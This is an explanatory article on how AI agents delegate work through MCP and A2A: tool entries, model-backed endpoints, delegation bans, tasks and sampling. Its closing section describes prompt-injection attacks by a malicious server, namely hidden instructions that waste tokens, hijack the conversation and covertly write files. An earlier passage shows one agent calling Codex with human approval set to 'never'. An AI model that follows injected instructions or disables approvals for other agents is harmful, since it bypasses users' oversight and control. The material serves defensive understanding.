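# Remote delegation between AI agents through the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent

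## Tools, agents and the two protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A) are open standards for passing work between AI systems and other software. MCP connects an AI application to tools and data, while A2A connects one AI agent to another. Both can run over the internet, so one company's agent may pass work to another company's software. That software may also contain its own AI model.

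### Models, agents and tool calls

A language model is a program that takes in text and generates more text in response. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, and the strongest models can answer questions, write code and plan a piece of work. But a model by itself produces only text, so it cannot look up today's weather, read a company's database or send an email.

A tool is a function that the program around the model can run for it, and an agent is a model that calls tools in a loop. Suppose a user asks an agent whether to take an umbrella in New York. The program sends the model the question and a list of available tools. The model generates a structured message that names the weather tool and gives "New York" as the place. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and calls the model again. The model may then call another tool or write its answer.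 The loop ends when the model's output contains no tool call.

The model chooses which tool to use at run time, rather than a programmer choosing it in advance. The Model Context Protocol specification page *Tools* (2026) calls this design "model-controlled". The model relies mainly on each tool's description, which the tool's developer writes in ordinary language. As a result, an operator (the person or organization that runs the agent) cannot tell from the agent's code alone where its requests will go.

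### How MCP works

Before MCP, developers had to write a separate connector for each data source they wanted an AI application to use. MCP replaces these with a common format and divides the work between three roles. The host is the application that runs the model, such as a chat program or a coding assistant. The server is a program that offers tools, either on the user's machine or as a remote service. The client is a connector inside the host, which creates one client for each server.

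The host has most of the control. According to the Model Context Protocol project's architecture overview, the host manages the connections, enforces security policies and keeps the full conversation. Each server should receive only the information it needs and not be able to "see into" other servers. These are design principles, though, and the model can copy any part of the conversation into the arguments it writes for each tool call.

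A server can offer three kinds of thing:

- Tools are functions that the model can call.
- Resources are pieces of data, such as a file or a database record, that the client can read from a given address.
- Prompts are ready-made templates for the model's input, with blanks to fill in.

Tools matter most for delegation because an agent normally requests work from a server by calling a tool. In the other direction, MCP's sampling feature lets a server request text from the client's model, but the project deprecated it in July 2026.

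MCP messages follow JSON-RPC, a convention by which one program calls a function in another. The request names a method and its parameters in JSON, a text format made of labelled fields. A client first sends a `tools/list` request and receives the name, description and expected arguments of each tool. Once the model has picked one, the client sends a `tools/call` request. Here is a short request modelled on the specification's weather example:

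```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "weather_lookup",
            "arguments": {"city": "New York"}}}
```

The server replies:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7,
 "result": {"resultType": "complete",
            "content": [{"type": "text",
                         "text": "Temperature: 72°F, partly cloudy"}],
            "isError": false}}
```

The shared `id` matches the reply to the request. The value `complete` means that the server has finished. If the server needs more input, such as a username or a confirmation, it returns `input_required` instead, and the client sends the call again with that input. Once the call is complete, the host passes the text under `content` to the model, and the loop continues.

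An MCP request now carries metadata giving the protocol version, the client application's name and the features the client supports. Under the previous revision, a client had to open a session with a remote server before it could call a tool, and every later request carried the session's identifier. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project's post on the release candidate shows how a call that used to take two messages now takes one, which any copy of the server can answer without information from earlier messages.

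### Agent2Agent and the history of both protocols

A2A covers exchanges between agents. *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) describes a "client" agent that formulates a task and a "remote" agent that acts on it. The remote agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its skills and address. The client follows each task by its identifier, without access to the remote agent's model, tools or memory.

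An agent can use both protocols in one job. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant manager's agent that needs an ingredient urgently. The agent reads the restaurant's inventory system through MCP and places the order with a supplier's agent through A2A. The supplier's agent can quote a price, report progress over several turns and suggest a substitute if the ingredient has run out.

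MCP and A2A began at different companies and now belong to the same foundation. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) made MCP public on November 25, 2024. Google launched A2A on April 9, 2025, and on June 23 donated it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source projects, as Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc (2025) reported in *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation*. IBM Research had launched a similar protocol, the Agent Communication Protocol, in March 2025. That August, its team stopped separate development and merged it into A2A to build a single, stronger standard, as Blair and Segal (2025) explained in *ACP Joins Forces with A2A*. In December 2025, Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) announced that MCP would pass to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund that Anthropic had co-founded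 under the Linux Foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block. A2A 1.0, the first stable version, followed on March 12, 2026. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, warns that almost every A2A guide from 2025, including Ghumare's own, now gets the details of the protocol's fields wrong. On August 17, 2026, Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) announced that A2A was joining MCP at the foundation. A2A stayed within the Linux Foundation but moved from its broader portfolio to its specialist foundation for agents, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) explained.

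### Remote delegation and the delegation ban

Remote delegation means handing work to a model or agent that runs outside the caller's system. The restaurant's order to the supplier's agent is a clear case. A weather lookup usually doesn't count, even if the server is on another continent, because ordinary code can answer it by reading a database.

An endpoint is a network address, or one named tool at that address, to which an agent can send a request. A plain tool is an endpoint that answers by running ordinary code, while a model-backed endpoint uses a language model, or a whole agent, to produce its answer. The difference matters because ordinary code follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance, whereas a model-backed endpoint may work out its steps as it goes, call further tools and send what it has received to other services.

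Some operators may not want their agents to create other agents or pass work to them. A delegation ban is an operator's rule against doing either.

Accountability is perhaps the strongest reason for such a rule. If an agent gives a customer bad advice, its operator can find the step that went wrong in the log of model outputs and tool calls. With delegated work, the operator's log stops at the request. Jones and Blount write that the remote agent "owns its execution", which means it can draw on information that the client never sees and use its own tools. They present this as an advantage because neither side has to adapt to the other's internal design, but it leaves the operator answerable for work it cannot reconstruct. When Google gave A2A away in June 2025, Surapaneni and colleagues listed trustworthy agent identity and delegated authority among the subjects that still needed open standards.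 Version 1.0 has since added signed Agent Cards, which let a client check that nobody has altered a card since its owner signed it but do not establish who answers for a bad result.

Delegation also weakens supervision. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications show confirmation prompts. But a person who approves a request to a remote agent approves only that request. Any tool calls the remote agent then makes fall under its operator's rules, which may be looser.

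The same specification advises clients to show users the inputs of a tool call before sending them, to prevent accidental or malicious leaks of private data. This check is easy when the input is a city name, but a request to draft a reply to a customer's complaint needs the complaint and quite possibly the customer's account history. Open-ended work tends to require more context than a lookup, and a remote agent that receives this context can pass it on to others.

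Every pass through an agent's loop uses a model, which costs money, and an agent that can create other agents can multiply the bill without any person deciding to spend more. Tasks can also take hours or even days, and Surapaneni and colleagues designed A2A for work of that length. An operator can cap spending on its own model account, but that cap does not cover a remote service that charges separately.

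A ban prevents useful delegation. In the launch example for A2A, a hiring manager's agent passes the search for candidates to specialized agents, and another agent later helps with background checks. Under a ban, the hiring manager's agent would have to do all of this itself or leave it to people. Operators therefore have good reason to want a narrow ban that blocks requests to other models but still allows plain tools.

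### Why local processes are easier to control

Such a ban is easiest to apply when everything runs on the operator's own machines, as it usually did in MCP's early days. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (Willison, 2024) describes the first servers as extra processes that the Claude desktop application started and then exchanged messages with directly. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) notes that local servers still run as child processes of the host, under the user's own identity, and that remote networks cannot reach them.

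An operator in this position can remove any function the host uses to start additional agents. It can also inspect a server's code before installing it, watch the process while it runs and shut it down. Running a server locally does not prevent it from calling a model over the internet, and the project recommends that servers connect directly to a model provider instead of using sampling. But the operator also controls the machine's network connection and the login keys stored on it, and can withhold both.

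Remote services offer none of these controls. A remote MCP server is typically a web service on a cloud platform, and an A2A agent may also run on another company's infrastructure. The calling agent's operator cannot list the processes there, read the code or cut the service off from a model provider. The remote service's operator can also put a model behind a tool that used to be plain code, without changing its address. The calling agent's operator can only decide whether to allow a connection and learn what it can from the messages that pass through.

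### Gateways and the central question

Organizations can make that choice in one place by using a gateway. A gateway is a proxy, a program that sits between agents and endpoints and relays their messages. It authenticates the sender, filters requests according to the operator's rules and keeps a log. For example, agentgateway, another project of the Agentic AI Foundation, manages routing, policy and monitoring for agent traffic. The latest revision of MCP simplifies the gateway's job by putting the method and the tool's name in the headers of each web request, where the gateway can read them without opening the message body (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

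With this information, a gateway can enforce rules about addresses, users and tool names. A delegation ban is harder to enforce because it depends on what lies behind the address. Blocking all A2A traffic would be simple but would not be enough. Jones and Blount distinguish the protocols by the type of interaction "rather than the code behind the endpoint," and add that one system may offer both interfaces. They also note that a simple A2A skill could appear to callers as an MCP tool. The weather reply shown earlier would have the same form whether it came from a few lines of ordinary code or from a language model. The central question is therefore whether a gateway can detect when a request reaches another model.

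## When an MCP tool call hands work to another model

Neither an MCP tool's listing on the server nor the reply to a call has a field that identifies what produced the answer. A developer can therefore put a language model or a whole agent behind any MCP tool, and some openly do.

### The tool entry and the reply

A `tools/list` request returns one entry for each tool. Model Context Protocol defines these fields:

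| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `name` | The identifier that the client puts in a call |
| `title`, `icons` | Optional text and images to show to users |
| `description` | Free text about what the tool does |
| `inputSchema` | The names and types of the arguments |
| `outputSchema` | Optional: the format of any structured result |
| `annotations` | Optional hints about behaviour, such as "read-only" |

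The two schemas are written in JSON Schema, a standard notation for specifying the fields a piece of JSON may contain and their types. They define the format of the data but give little information about how the server will use it. An argument of type `string` could hold the name of a city, the text of a contract or a page of instructions for an agent. If a tool has an output schema, the server must return data that fits it. Developers can make a language model return data in a fixed format too, so an output schema doesn't show that the tool runs only ordinary code.

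A server may also list different tools for callers with different login permissions. Its developer may change the tools at any time, so an operator's review of the list can become outdated.

The `content` field of a `tools/call` reply can hold text, images, audio, files, or links to files. Structured data goes in a separate field, `structuredContent`, usually with a copy in `content` for older clients. If the tool fails, for example because the caller gave a departure date in the past, the server returns an ordinary result with `isError` set to true so that the calling model can correct the mistake and retry. Under the July 2026 revision, servers should also include their own name and version in each reply, according to the protocol's changelog. These identify the server program, which may or may not use a model.

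### Two servers with the same entry

Suppose a law firm's agent needs the main terms of a supply contract, and two companies each run an MCP server with a tool for this. Both publish the same entry:

```json
{"name": "summarize_contract",
 "description": "Return the parties, end date and notice period",
 "inputSchema": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {"contract": {"type": "string"}},
   "required": ["contract"]},
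 "outputSchema": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "parties": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}},
     "endDate": {"type": "string"},
     "noticeDays": {"type": "integer"}},
   "required": ["parties", "endDate", "noticeDays"]}}
```

The first company's server runs fixed code. It searches the text for phrases such as "terminates on" and "days' notice" and copies the dates and numbers next to them. The second company's server starts an agent. Its model reads the whole contract, checks the parties' names against a company register with a tool of its own, and then fills in the three fields. The law firm's client sends the same request to either server, with the text of the contract as the only argument. Both can return this reply:

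```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 12,
 "result": {
   "resultType": "complete",
   "content": [{"type": "text",
     "text": "{\"parties\": [\"Acme Ltd\", \"Borealis GmbH\"], \"endDate\": \"2027-12-31\", \"noticeDays\": 90}"}],
   "structuredContent": {
     "parties": ["Acme Ltd", "Borealis GmbH"],
     "endDate": "2027-12-31",
     "noticeDays": 90},
   "isError": false}}
```

On a standard contract, even the values would match. If an amendment on the last page moved the end date, the agent might find it where the fixed code did not, but the client would see only a different date in the same field. The servers' speed, or their answers over many calls, might still give some clues. The second company has not lied in its entry, because the `description` field is for what a tool does and both descriptions are accurate.

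It is just as easy to assume that a tool calls a language model when it doesn't. *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) demonstrates a tool called `generate_report`, which takes a topic and a tone ("formal or casual"). These arguments look like instructions for a language model, but the sample reply consists of stock sentences with the topic and tone filled in, which a few lines of ordinary code could produce. The entry calls the report "simulated", though MCP didn't require that label.

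### Degrees of "model-backed"

The contract example compares two extremes, and many real tools fall between them. It helps to separate five cases by what produces the answer:

| What produces the answer | Example | What the caller's operator cannot predict |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | A lookup in a database | Little, as a programmer wrote the steps in advance |
| A small classifier or embedding model | A spam filter, or a search that ranks documents by meaning | Which label or score the model will give |
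| One language-model call | A summary of a document | The wording and accuracy of the text |
| An agent loop with its own tools | A coding agent | Which actions the agent will take, and how many model calls it will make |
| An agent that passes work on | A research agent that starts further agents or hires a person | Who else will receive the work |

A classifier sorts its input into fixed categories. An embedding model turns text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Both are trained models, but neither writes an answer or takes instructions, so "model-backed" properly applies only from the third row down. Many of the reasons for banning delegation apply only from the fourth row down, where a model chooses what to do next.

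A tool can be complicated without using a model. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) describes a common design in which one tool carries out a complete workflow and returns a single summary. In the paper's example, the tool responds to one request by opening a ticket in a company's issue tracker, alerting the person responsible on Slack and emailing them. The sample code for this tool contains no model.

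Rodrigues and Vas derived five such designs from fifteen servers, and none of the five depends on whether a model answers the call. In one of them, the proxy aggregator, a server gathers the tools of many other servers into one list and forwards each call to the server that provides the tool. An operator may therefore know and trust the company that runs the aggregator without knowing whether a call to a particular tool reaches an agent.

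### Four hard cases

Some common tools are hard to place even when the caller knows exactly how they work.

A search tool that returns ten links under an AI-written summary is model-backed because part of its answer comes from a language model. Ordinary code, perhaps with an embedding model, can find the links, and one language-model call writes the summary. A caller that discards the summary gets the same links a plain search engine would return, but the model has still processed the query and the web pages, which may contain text designed to mislead it.

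A translation service seems best classed as model-backed, but as only a weak case of delegation. Modern translation services generally use a neural network that takes in text in one language and generates text in another, which is a language model on a literal reading of the definition. But the caller has specified the job completely, and the service chooses only the wording. Few people would say that a firm had delegated its correspondence by having a letter translated this way.

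A database tool that accepts plain-language questions is harder to classify. Typically, a model turns the question into a database query, and ordinary code runs the query and returns the figures. Such a tool is model-backed, although its replies look like those of a plain tool because every number comes from the database. If someone asks how many customers left last quarter, the model has to decide whether a customer who paused a subscription has "left". The caller gets a precise number but may never learn how the model interpreted the question, so a wrong choice would be hard to notice. Plain-language input alone doesn't show that a tool is model-backed, however. Rodrigues and Vas describe servers that accept dates and names in everyday language, and ordinary code can handle a phrase like "next Tuesday".

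Finally, a server may return a stored answer that a model wrote earlier. No model receives the new request, so the call adds no model charges, but the answer still contains any mistakes the model made. The same tool may return a stored answer to one caller and run a model for the next, whose question is new, so "model-backed" sometimes describes a single call better than it describes an endpoint.

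Three separate questions run through these cases:

| Tool | Does a model receive the request? | Did a model write the answer? | Does a model choose further steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with an AI summary | Yes | In part | No |
| Translation service | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plain-language database tool | Yes | Usually only the query | Only which query to run |
| Answer stored yesterday | No | Yes | No |
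| Contract agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The purpose of a ban decides the cut-off

Agent loops matter most to an operator who wants to limit spending, because a loop may run for five calls or five hundred. A single model call has a maximum length, which limits its cost and lets a provider charge a fixed price. This operator could allow translation and AI search summaries but block the contract agent, unless the agent's provider also charges a fixed price.

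The supervision a tool needs depends on whether its model's output can lead to actions. The plain-language database tool is fairly harmless if its account can only read data. If the account can also delete records and the code runs whatever query the model writes, a single model call can do serious damage without any loop. The operator would have to ask about the tool's permissions as well as its design.

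Private data is a different problem, because whether a tool calls a model is a poor guide to where the data will end up. The ticket tool that Rodrigues and Vas describe sends ticket contents to an issue tracker, a chat service and an email system. A firm that has promised to keep a client's contract confidential needs to restrict which companies may receive it, whatever software they run. An agent adds to the risk, since even its operator may not foresee where it will send the contract.

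An operator who must be able to explain every answer, such as a bank that turns down a loan, needs the strictest cut-off. Even the stored answer would then count as model-backed, because nobody can trace its reasoning through a program's steps. Some small classifiers would probably count too, since a score from a trained network can be just as hard to explain.

Two operators can therefore classify the same tool differently and both be right. The wording of a ban also affects how hard it is to apply. "No language models" blocks a lot of useful software, while "no remote agents" allows translation and search but requires a finer distinction, between an endpoint that calls a model once and one that runs it in a loop. MCP's tool entry has no field for that either.

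### Tools that are openly agents

Some MCP tools are explicitly described as handing work to another agent. DialogBrain, an inbox service that gathers messages from WhatsApp, Telegram, email and other channels, has a remote MCP server with a tool called `agent_handoff`. According to the description reproduced in Glama's *DialogBrain*, a public directory page, the tool is used to "delegate a multi-step task" such as research, booking or scheduling to a planning agent.

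The tool has one required argument, `task_description`, in which the calling model explains the job in plain language. According to the tool's entry, the caller should include everything the planner needs, including any context already gathered in the current voice call. A short request can therefore send much of a private conversation to the remote agent. A second argument, `model`, lets the caller choose which language model will do the work. A third, `agent_id`, passes the task to another agent in the same workspace, which uses its own instructions, tools and model regardless of the `model` argument. The reply contains a `final_answer` for the calling agent to read out in a sentence. DialogBrain records the link between the two agents' work in its own administration pages.

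Another DialogBrain tool, `agents_create`, sets up a new agent, which is what a delegation ban forbids. The new agent can run in several modes that cover most of the degrees above. In one mode it matches patterns without any AI. In the default mode a small language model filters messages and answers the simple ones, and a larger model with tools handles the rest. In a third mode the agent plans and carries out several steps by itself. Whether a message reaches a model, and which one, can therefore depend on the agent's mode or on the message itself.

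A caller can question any of these agents with `agents_ask`. The reply is unusually informative because it includes the mode, the model used and the number of tokens, the small units of text that providers use to measure and charge for a model's work. Glama's page shows that a server can report these details if its developer chooses to, though the caller learns them only after the work is done.

A second example is Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can read and edit files and run commands on a computer. The command `codex mcp-server` turns it into an MCP server with two tools. OpenAI's *Use Codex with the Agents SDK* explains that the `codex` tool starts a session from a written prompt and the `codex-reply` tool continues one with a further prompt. Codex starts as a process on the caller's machine, but the setup requires a key to OpenAI's models.

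The optional arguments of the `codex` tool let the caller choose the model, replace the agent's default instructions and set its access to the machine, from reading files to unrestricted control. The caller can also decide whether Codex must seek approval before running commands. Since the calling model writes the arguments of a tool call, one model can switch off human approval for another. In OpenAI's own example, one agent designs a small browser game and a second has Codex build it and save it to disk. The second agent's instructions require it to call Codex with approval set to "never".

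Codex returns its answer as an ordinary tool result. The documentation's sample reply contains an identifier for continuing the session and one line about a command for listing files, which a lookup table could also have supplied.

OpenAI deprecated `codex mcp-server` on August 24, 2026. Six days later, *codex mcp-server Is Deprecated* (2026) reported that the command still worked but printed a warning. A later Chinese edition of OpenAI's documentation, *将 Codex 与 Agents SDK 搭配使用*, still describes both tools for existing users but directs everyone else to the Codex App Server, OpenAI's own interface to Codex.

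OpenAI first tried to connect Codex to the VS Code editor through MCP and found this difficult, as Chen (2026) explained in February in *Unlocking the Codex harness*. MCP was an awkward fit because one request to a coding agent can lead to many steps, and the editor needs to show edits as they happen and pause when the agent requires approval. The App Server instead keeps a connection open on which both sides can send messages at any time.

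Other agents can still delegate to Codex after the deprecation. *codex mcp-server Is Deprecated* recommends replacing the server with a function inside the calling agent's program that starts Codex through the App Server. An operator who monitors only MCP traffic would then no longer see the calling agent hand work to Codex.

OpenAI also runs an MCP server that does not hand work to another model. It gives agents read-only access to the company's developer documentation, and OpenAI states that it "does not call the OpenAI API on your behalf". That statement appears on a web page for human readers, but `tools/list` has no field where a client could look for it.

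### The Tasks extension

Agents are often slow, which causes trouble for a protocol built around prompt replies to requests. If a job takes an hour, the client may give up or lose the connection, and MCP's early rules gave it no standard way to recover the result. *SEP-1686* (Bansal and Chang, 2025), a formal proposal to change MCP, describes six such cases from Amazon and its customers. One involved research tools that start several agents and search over many rounds. Another was a customer-service system in which agents communicated through MCP and a slow agent held up all the others.

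Developers had worked around the problem by splitting a job into two tools, one to start it and one to fetch the result. The calling model then had to check back for the result. According to Bansal and Chang, the model would sometimes check once, say it was waiting and end its turn, after which nothing happened until the user wrote again. One team found that its model made up job names.

MCP gained an experimental answer, called tasks, in November 2025, and the project redesigned it as an optional extension for the July 2026 revision. A task is a record of unfinished work that the client can consult later. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* sets out the procedure, which would work as follows if the contract agent had a long and complicated agreement to read:

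1. The client sends a normal `tools/call` request. The request's metadata lists the Tasks extension among the features that the client supports.
2. The server either returns the result at once or creates a task and returns a handle, a short reply with the task's identifier. The client has no way to request one or the other.
3. The client sends `tasks/get` with the identifier every few seconds, at an interval that the server suggests. Each reply gives the task's status, which is `working` for now.
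4. The agent discovers that two versions of the contract disagree and needs to know which one is in force. The server changes the status to `input_required` and puts the question in its next reply to `tasks/get`. The client passes the question to the user or the model and sends the answer in a `tasks/update` request. The status then returns to `working`.
5. When the agent finishes, the status becomes `completed`. The next reply to `tasks/get` contains the summary, in the same format as an ordinary tool result.

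The handle in the second step looks like this:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 13,
 "result": {
   "resultType": "task",
   "taskId": "786512e2-9e0d-44bd-8f29-789f320fe840",
   "status": "working",
   "createdAt": "2026-12-01T10:30:00Z",
   "lastUpdatedAt": "2026-12-01T10:30:00Z",
   "ttlMs": 3600000,
   "pollIntervalMs": 5000}}
```

The last two numbers are in milliseconds. The server will keep the task for an hour, and the suggested interval between checks is five seconds. The server must save the task before it sends the handle, so that the first `tasks/get` can find it.

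The 2025 version of tasks gave the client more control but was harder to use. According to *SEP-2663*, the proposal for the redesign (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026), a client first had to find out which tools supported tasks and then request one explicitly. If a question came up during a job, the client had to hold a connection open until the entire job ended. Now a single declaration covers every tool, and the client receives questions through the same regular checks it uses for everything else. However, any call from a client with the extension may become a long job that nobody on the client's side requested. Chang and McCaffrey expect tasks to move into the core of MCP once enough developers have adopted them.

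This design suits delegated work. The client can store the identifier, crash, restart an hour later and pick up where it left off. The program around the model checks on the task, so the calling agent can do other work and no longer has to remember to return. The remote agent can also ask for a missing fact instead of guessing. A2A has had similar tasks since its launch.

An operator has weaker control over a running task. A client can send `tasks/cancel`, but the server only has to acknowledge the message. It need not stop the work, and the task may still end as `completed`. MCP's usual progress and log messages are not available for tasks, which leaves only the status and an optional line of text. Chen's complaint that an editor could not follow Codex's edits through MCP would therefore still largely apply. A task also gets the status `completed` when the tool itself reports an error, because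 the extension reserves `failed` for errors in the protocol's own messages.

A task handle is a weak sign that an agent is at work, since much ordinary software is slow too. One of the six cases in Bansal and Chang's proposal was a system that ran thousands of software tests, and Model Context Protocol's first example of a task is a weather lookup. According to Model Context Protocol, the project's C# development kit can automatically wrap a server's tools as tasks. And a fast agent, or one whose developer never adopted the extension, returns no handle.

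## Sampling, by which an MCP server uses the client's model

Sampling reverses the usual direction of work in MCP. The server responds to a request by sending the client a prompt, the client's model generates text from it, and the server uses that text to complete the request. So the server needs neither its own model nor an account with a model provider. The name refers to how a language model generates text, by drawing each token from a range of likely ones.

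A delegation ban mainly covers work that an operator's agent sends out, but sampling lets someone else's server give the operator's model a task at the operator's expense. The operator can see and refuse these requests. The MCP project has deprecated sampling and now recommends that servers call model providers directly, which the operator can't see, so model-backed tools could become harder to recognize.

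### One request from start to finish

Suppose a third company offers the law firm a `summarize_contract` tool with the same entry as the other two. Its server has neither code for finding dates in a contract nor a model, so it uses the law firm's model. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) defines the request the server makes to use that model, and Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* specifies how the server sends it under the July 2026 revision.

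The client first calls the tool in the normal way. The request's metadata, shortened here, includes a declaration that the client supports sampling:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 20, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "summarize_contract",
   "arguments": {"contract": "SUPPLY AGREEMENT between Acme Ltd..."},
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {"sampling": {}}}}}
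```

The server cannot finish the job alone, so it returns an `input_required` result with a `sampling/createMessage` request inside:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 20,
 "result": {
   "resultType": "input_required",
   "inputRequests": {
     "terms": {
       "method": "sampling/createMessage",
       "params": {
         "systemPrompt": "You extract key terms from contracts.",
         "messages": [{"role": "user", "content": {"type": "text",
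           "text": "List the parties, end date and notice period. If an amendment changes a date, use the new one. SUPPLY AGREEMENT between Acme Ltd..."}}],
         "modelPreferences": {
           "hints": [{"name": "claude"}],
           "costPriority": 0.3,
           "speedPriority": 0.2,
           "intelligencePriority": 0.8},
         "maxTokens": 300}}},
   "requestState": "k3Jx9..."}}
```

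The server writes all of this, but the client has to follow only some of it:

- `systemPrompt` holds standing instructions that come before the conversation. The client may change or drop them without informing the server.
- `messages` is the conversation that the model should continue. The role `user` marks text addressed to the model, although no user wrote it here.
- `modelPreferences` gives weights from 0 to 1 for low cost, speed and capability, and can suggest a model by part of its name. The client makes the final choice, so a client without access to Claude may use a similar model from Google.
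- `maxTokens` is the maximum length of the answer, and the client must respect it.

If the user approves, the client sends the prompt to its model. It then calls the tool again with the model's answer attached:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 21, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "summarize_contract",
   "arguments": {"contract": "SUPPLY AGREEMENT between Acme Ltd..."},
   "inputResponses": {
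     "terms": {
       "role": "assistant",
       "content": {"type": "text",
         "text": "Acme Ltd and Borealis GmbH. Ends 31 December 2027. Notice: 90 days."},
       "model": "host-model",
       "stopReason": "endTurn"}},
   "requestState": "k3Jx9..."}}
```

The label `terms` links the answer to the question, `model` names the model that wrote it, and `endTurn` means the model stopped on its own rather than at the token limit. The second call has a new `id` because MCP treats it as an independent request. The server might not keep a record of the first call, so `requestState` contains whatever it needs to resume. The client must return this string unchanged and must not try to read it. A malicious client could still alter it, so the server has to check the string before relying on it for anything important, such as permissions.

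The server now sorts the model's text into the three fields of its output schema and returns an ordinary `complete` result. This result looks the same to the law firm's agent as the replies from the other two companies.

The law firm's model had the contract all along, since it wrote the contract into the tool call's arguments. The company's real contribution was a good prompt. The arrangement differs from a server that calls a model provider itself in several ways:

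| | Sampling | Direct call by the server |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the prompt? | The server, though the client can edit it | The server |
| Who chooses the model? | The client | The server |
| Who pays for the model? | The client's user or operator | The server's operator |
| Who can read the prompt and the answer? | The client, its model provider and the server | The server and its model provider |

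### Approval and refusal

The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a sampling request. It also recommends that the application let users read and edit the prompt before the model receives it, and check the answer before the server receives it. The specification lets each developer decide how to design the approval screen.

In practice, approval depends on the application developer's code. *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, part of Model Context Protocol's documentation for the Ruby development kit, describes a client that handles the whole exchange automatically. Once the developer has registered a function for sampling, the client passes each request to it and repeats the tool call with the answer. If that function sends prompts straight to a model, no person sees them.

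Under the July 2026 revision, a client whose user declines a sampling request doesn't repeat the call, since the server has already replied and is not waiting. A client can also decline in advance by leaving `sampling` out of its metadata, in which case the server must not send sampling requests. Because the host creates a separate client for each server, it can in principle offer sampling to a trusted server and withhold it from the rest.

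In earlier revisions, a server sent `sampling/createMessage` as a separate message over a connection that both sides held open, and the specification only recommended that it do so while handling a client request. Sampling must now be tied to a client request. The Model Context Protocol project explained in May 2026 that this ensures users never receive a prompt "out of nowhere". Every sampling request therefore traces back to something the user or the agent started, though not always to a tool call. A server may also answer a request for a resource or a prompt template with `input_required`, so reading a file can also incur model charges.

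### Tools in sampling requests

Until November 2025, a server could request only text, images or audio through sampling. SEP-1577, a Model Context Protocol proposal adopted in that month's revision, let the server include tools for the model to call. Its stated aim was to let servers "run their own agentic loops using the client's tokens", still under the user's supervision.

The specification's example is a question about the weather in Paris and London:

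1. The client calls a tool on the server.
2. The server returns a sampling request containing the question and the definition of a tool named `get_weather`.
3. The user approves, and the client passes both to its model.
4. The model's output contains two tool calls, one for each city. The user reviews them, and the client sends them to the server by repeating its original call.
5. The server runs `get_weather` twice. It then returns a new sampling request with the question, the model's two tool calls, both results and the tool definition.
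6. The user approves the continuation, and the model writes a comparison of the two cities.
7. The user approves the text. The client repeats its call once more with the text attached, and the server uses it to finish the job.

A single tool call has turned into three requests, two uses of the model and four approvals. Each further round would add one use of the model and two approvals, so a user who read everything in a ten-round loop would face twenty decisions. Every round also resends the conversation so far to the model, and the client pays to process it again. SEP-1577 left ways of reducing this cost to later proposals.

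These are the steps of an ordinary agent loop with the work split differently:

| Part of the loop | Ordinary agent | Sampling with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the instructions | The host and its user | The server |
| Chooses the available tools | The host | The server |
| Runs the tools | The host, through its clients | The server |
| Runs and pays for the model | The host | The host |
| Starts another round | The host | The server, if the client agrees |

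In effect, the server creates an agent that runs alongside the user's agent and is billed to the same client account. The new agent has its own instructions, conversation and tools. Its tools need not appear in the server's `tools/list` reply, so an operator who has reviewed that list may still encounter unfamiliar ones. The client sees the name and arguments of each tool call, but it must rely on the server's report of what the tool did.

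The new agent also cannot automatically use the host's own tools or read the user's main conversation. SEP-1577 discusses letting a client add tools from other servers to a sampling request, and suggests that clients may already be free to do this. It also warns that a user who approved a Gmail tool by mistake would give the requesting server access to private emails. An older field, `includeContext`, lets a server request material from every server connected to the host. A client may ignore the field, and the project has deprecated it.

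Whether a delegation ban covers such a loop depends on its wording. A rule against remote models would allow it, because the operator's agent has only called a tool and no outside model has done any work. A rule against creating agents might forbid it, although the server created this one, not the operator's agent. An operator who wants to exclude these loops should refuse sampling altogether. Accepting plain sampling but not tools protects a client only partly, because a server can describe its tools in an ordinary prompt and extract the model's choices from the text it returns. According to SEP-1577, servers could use this workaround before the change.

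The presence of a tool also doesn't prove that an agent is at work. Developers who want an answer in a fixed format often define a single tool with the right fields and require the model to call it. The server then reads the arguments and never runs the tool. The third company could get its contract terms this way by using the model only once.

### Attacks by malicious servers

Sampling lets a server send text of its choosing to the client's model. The main danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads and the model follows them.

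Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried this on a widely used coding assistant that it did not name. The team assumed that the assistant and its model worked correctly and that only the server was malicious. It built a server with a working tool for summarizing code, and the tool added hidden instructions to its sampling requests. The researchers demonstrated three attacks:

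- In the resource theft attack, the model wrote a fictional story after the summary. This used about 1,000 extra words of output, charged to the user.
- In the conversation hijacking attack, the model included new instructions in its answer, which then became part of the user's main conversation. The assistant answered the next question in pirate speak.
- In the covert tool use attack, the model also called a tool that saved its answer to a file on the user's machine. The answer mentioned the file, but in the middle of the summary, where few users would notice.

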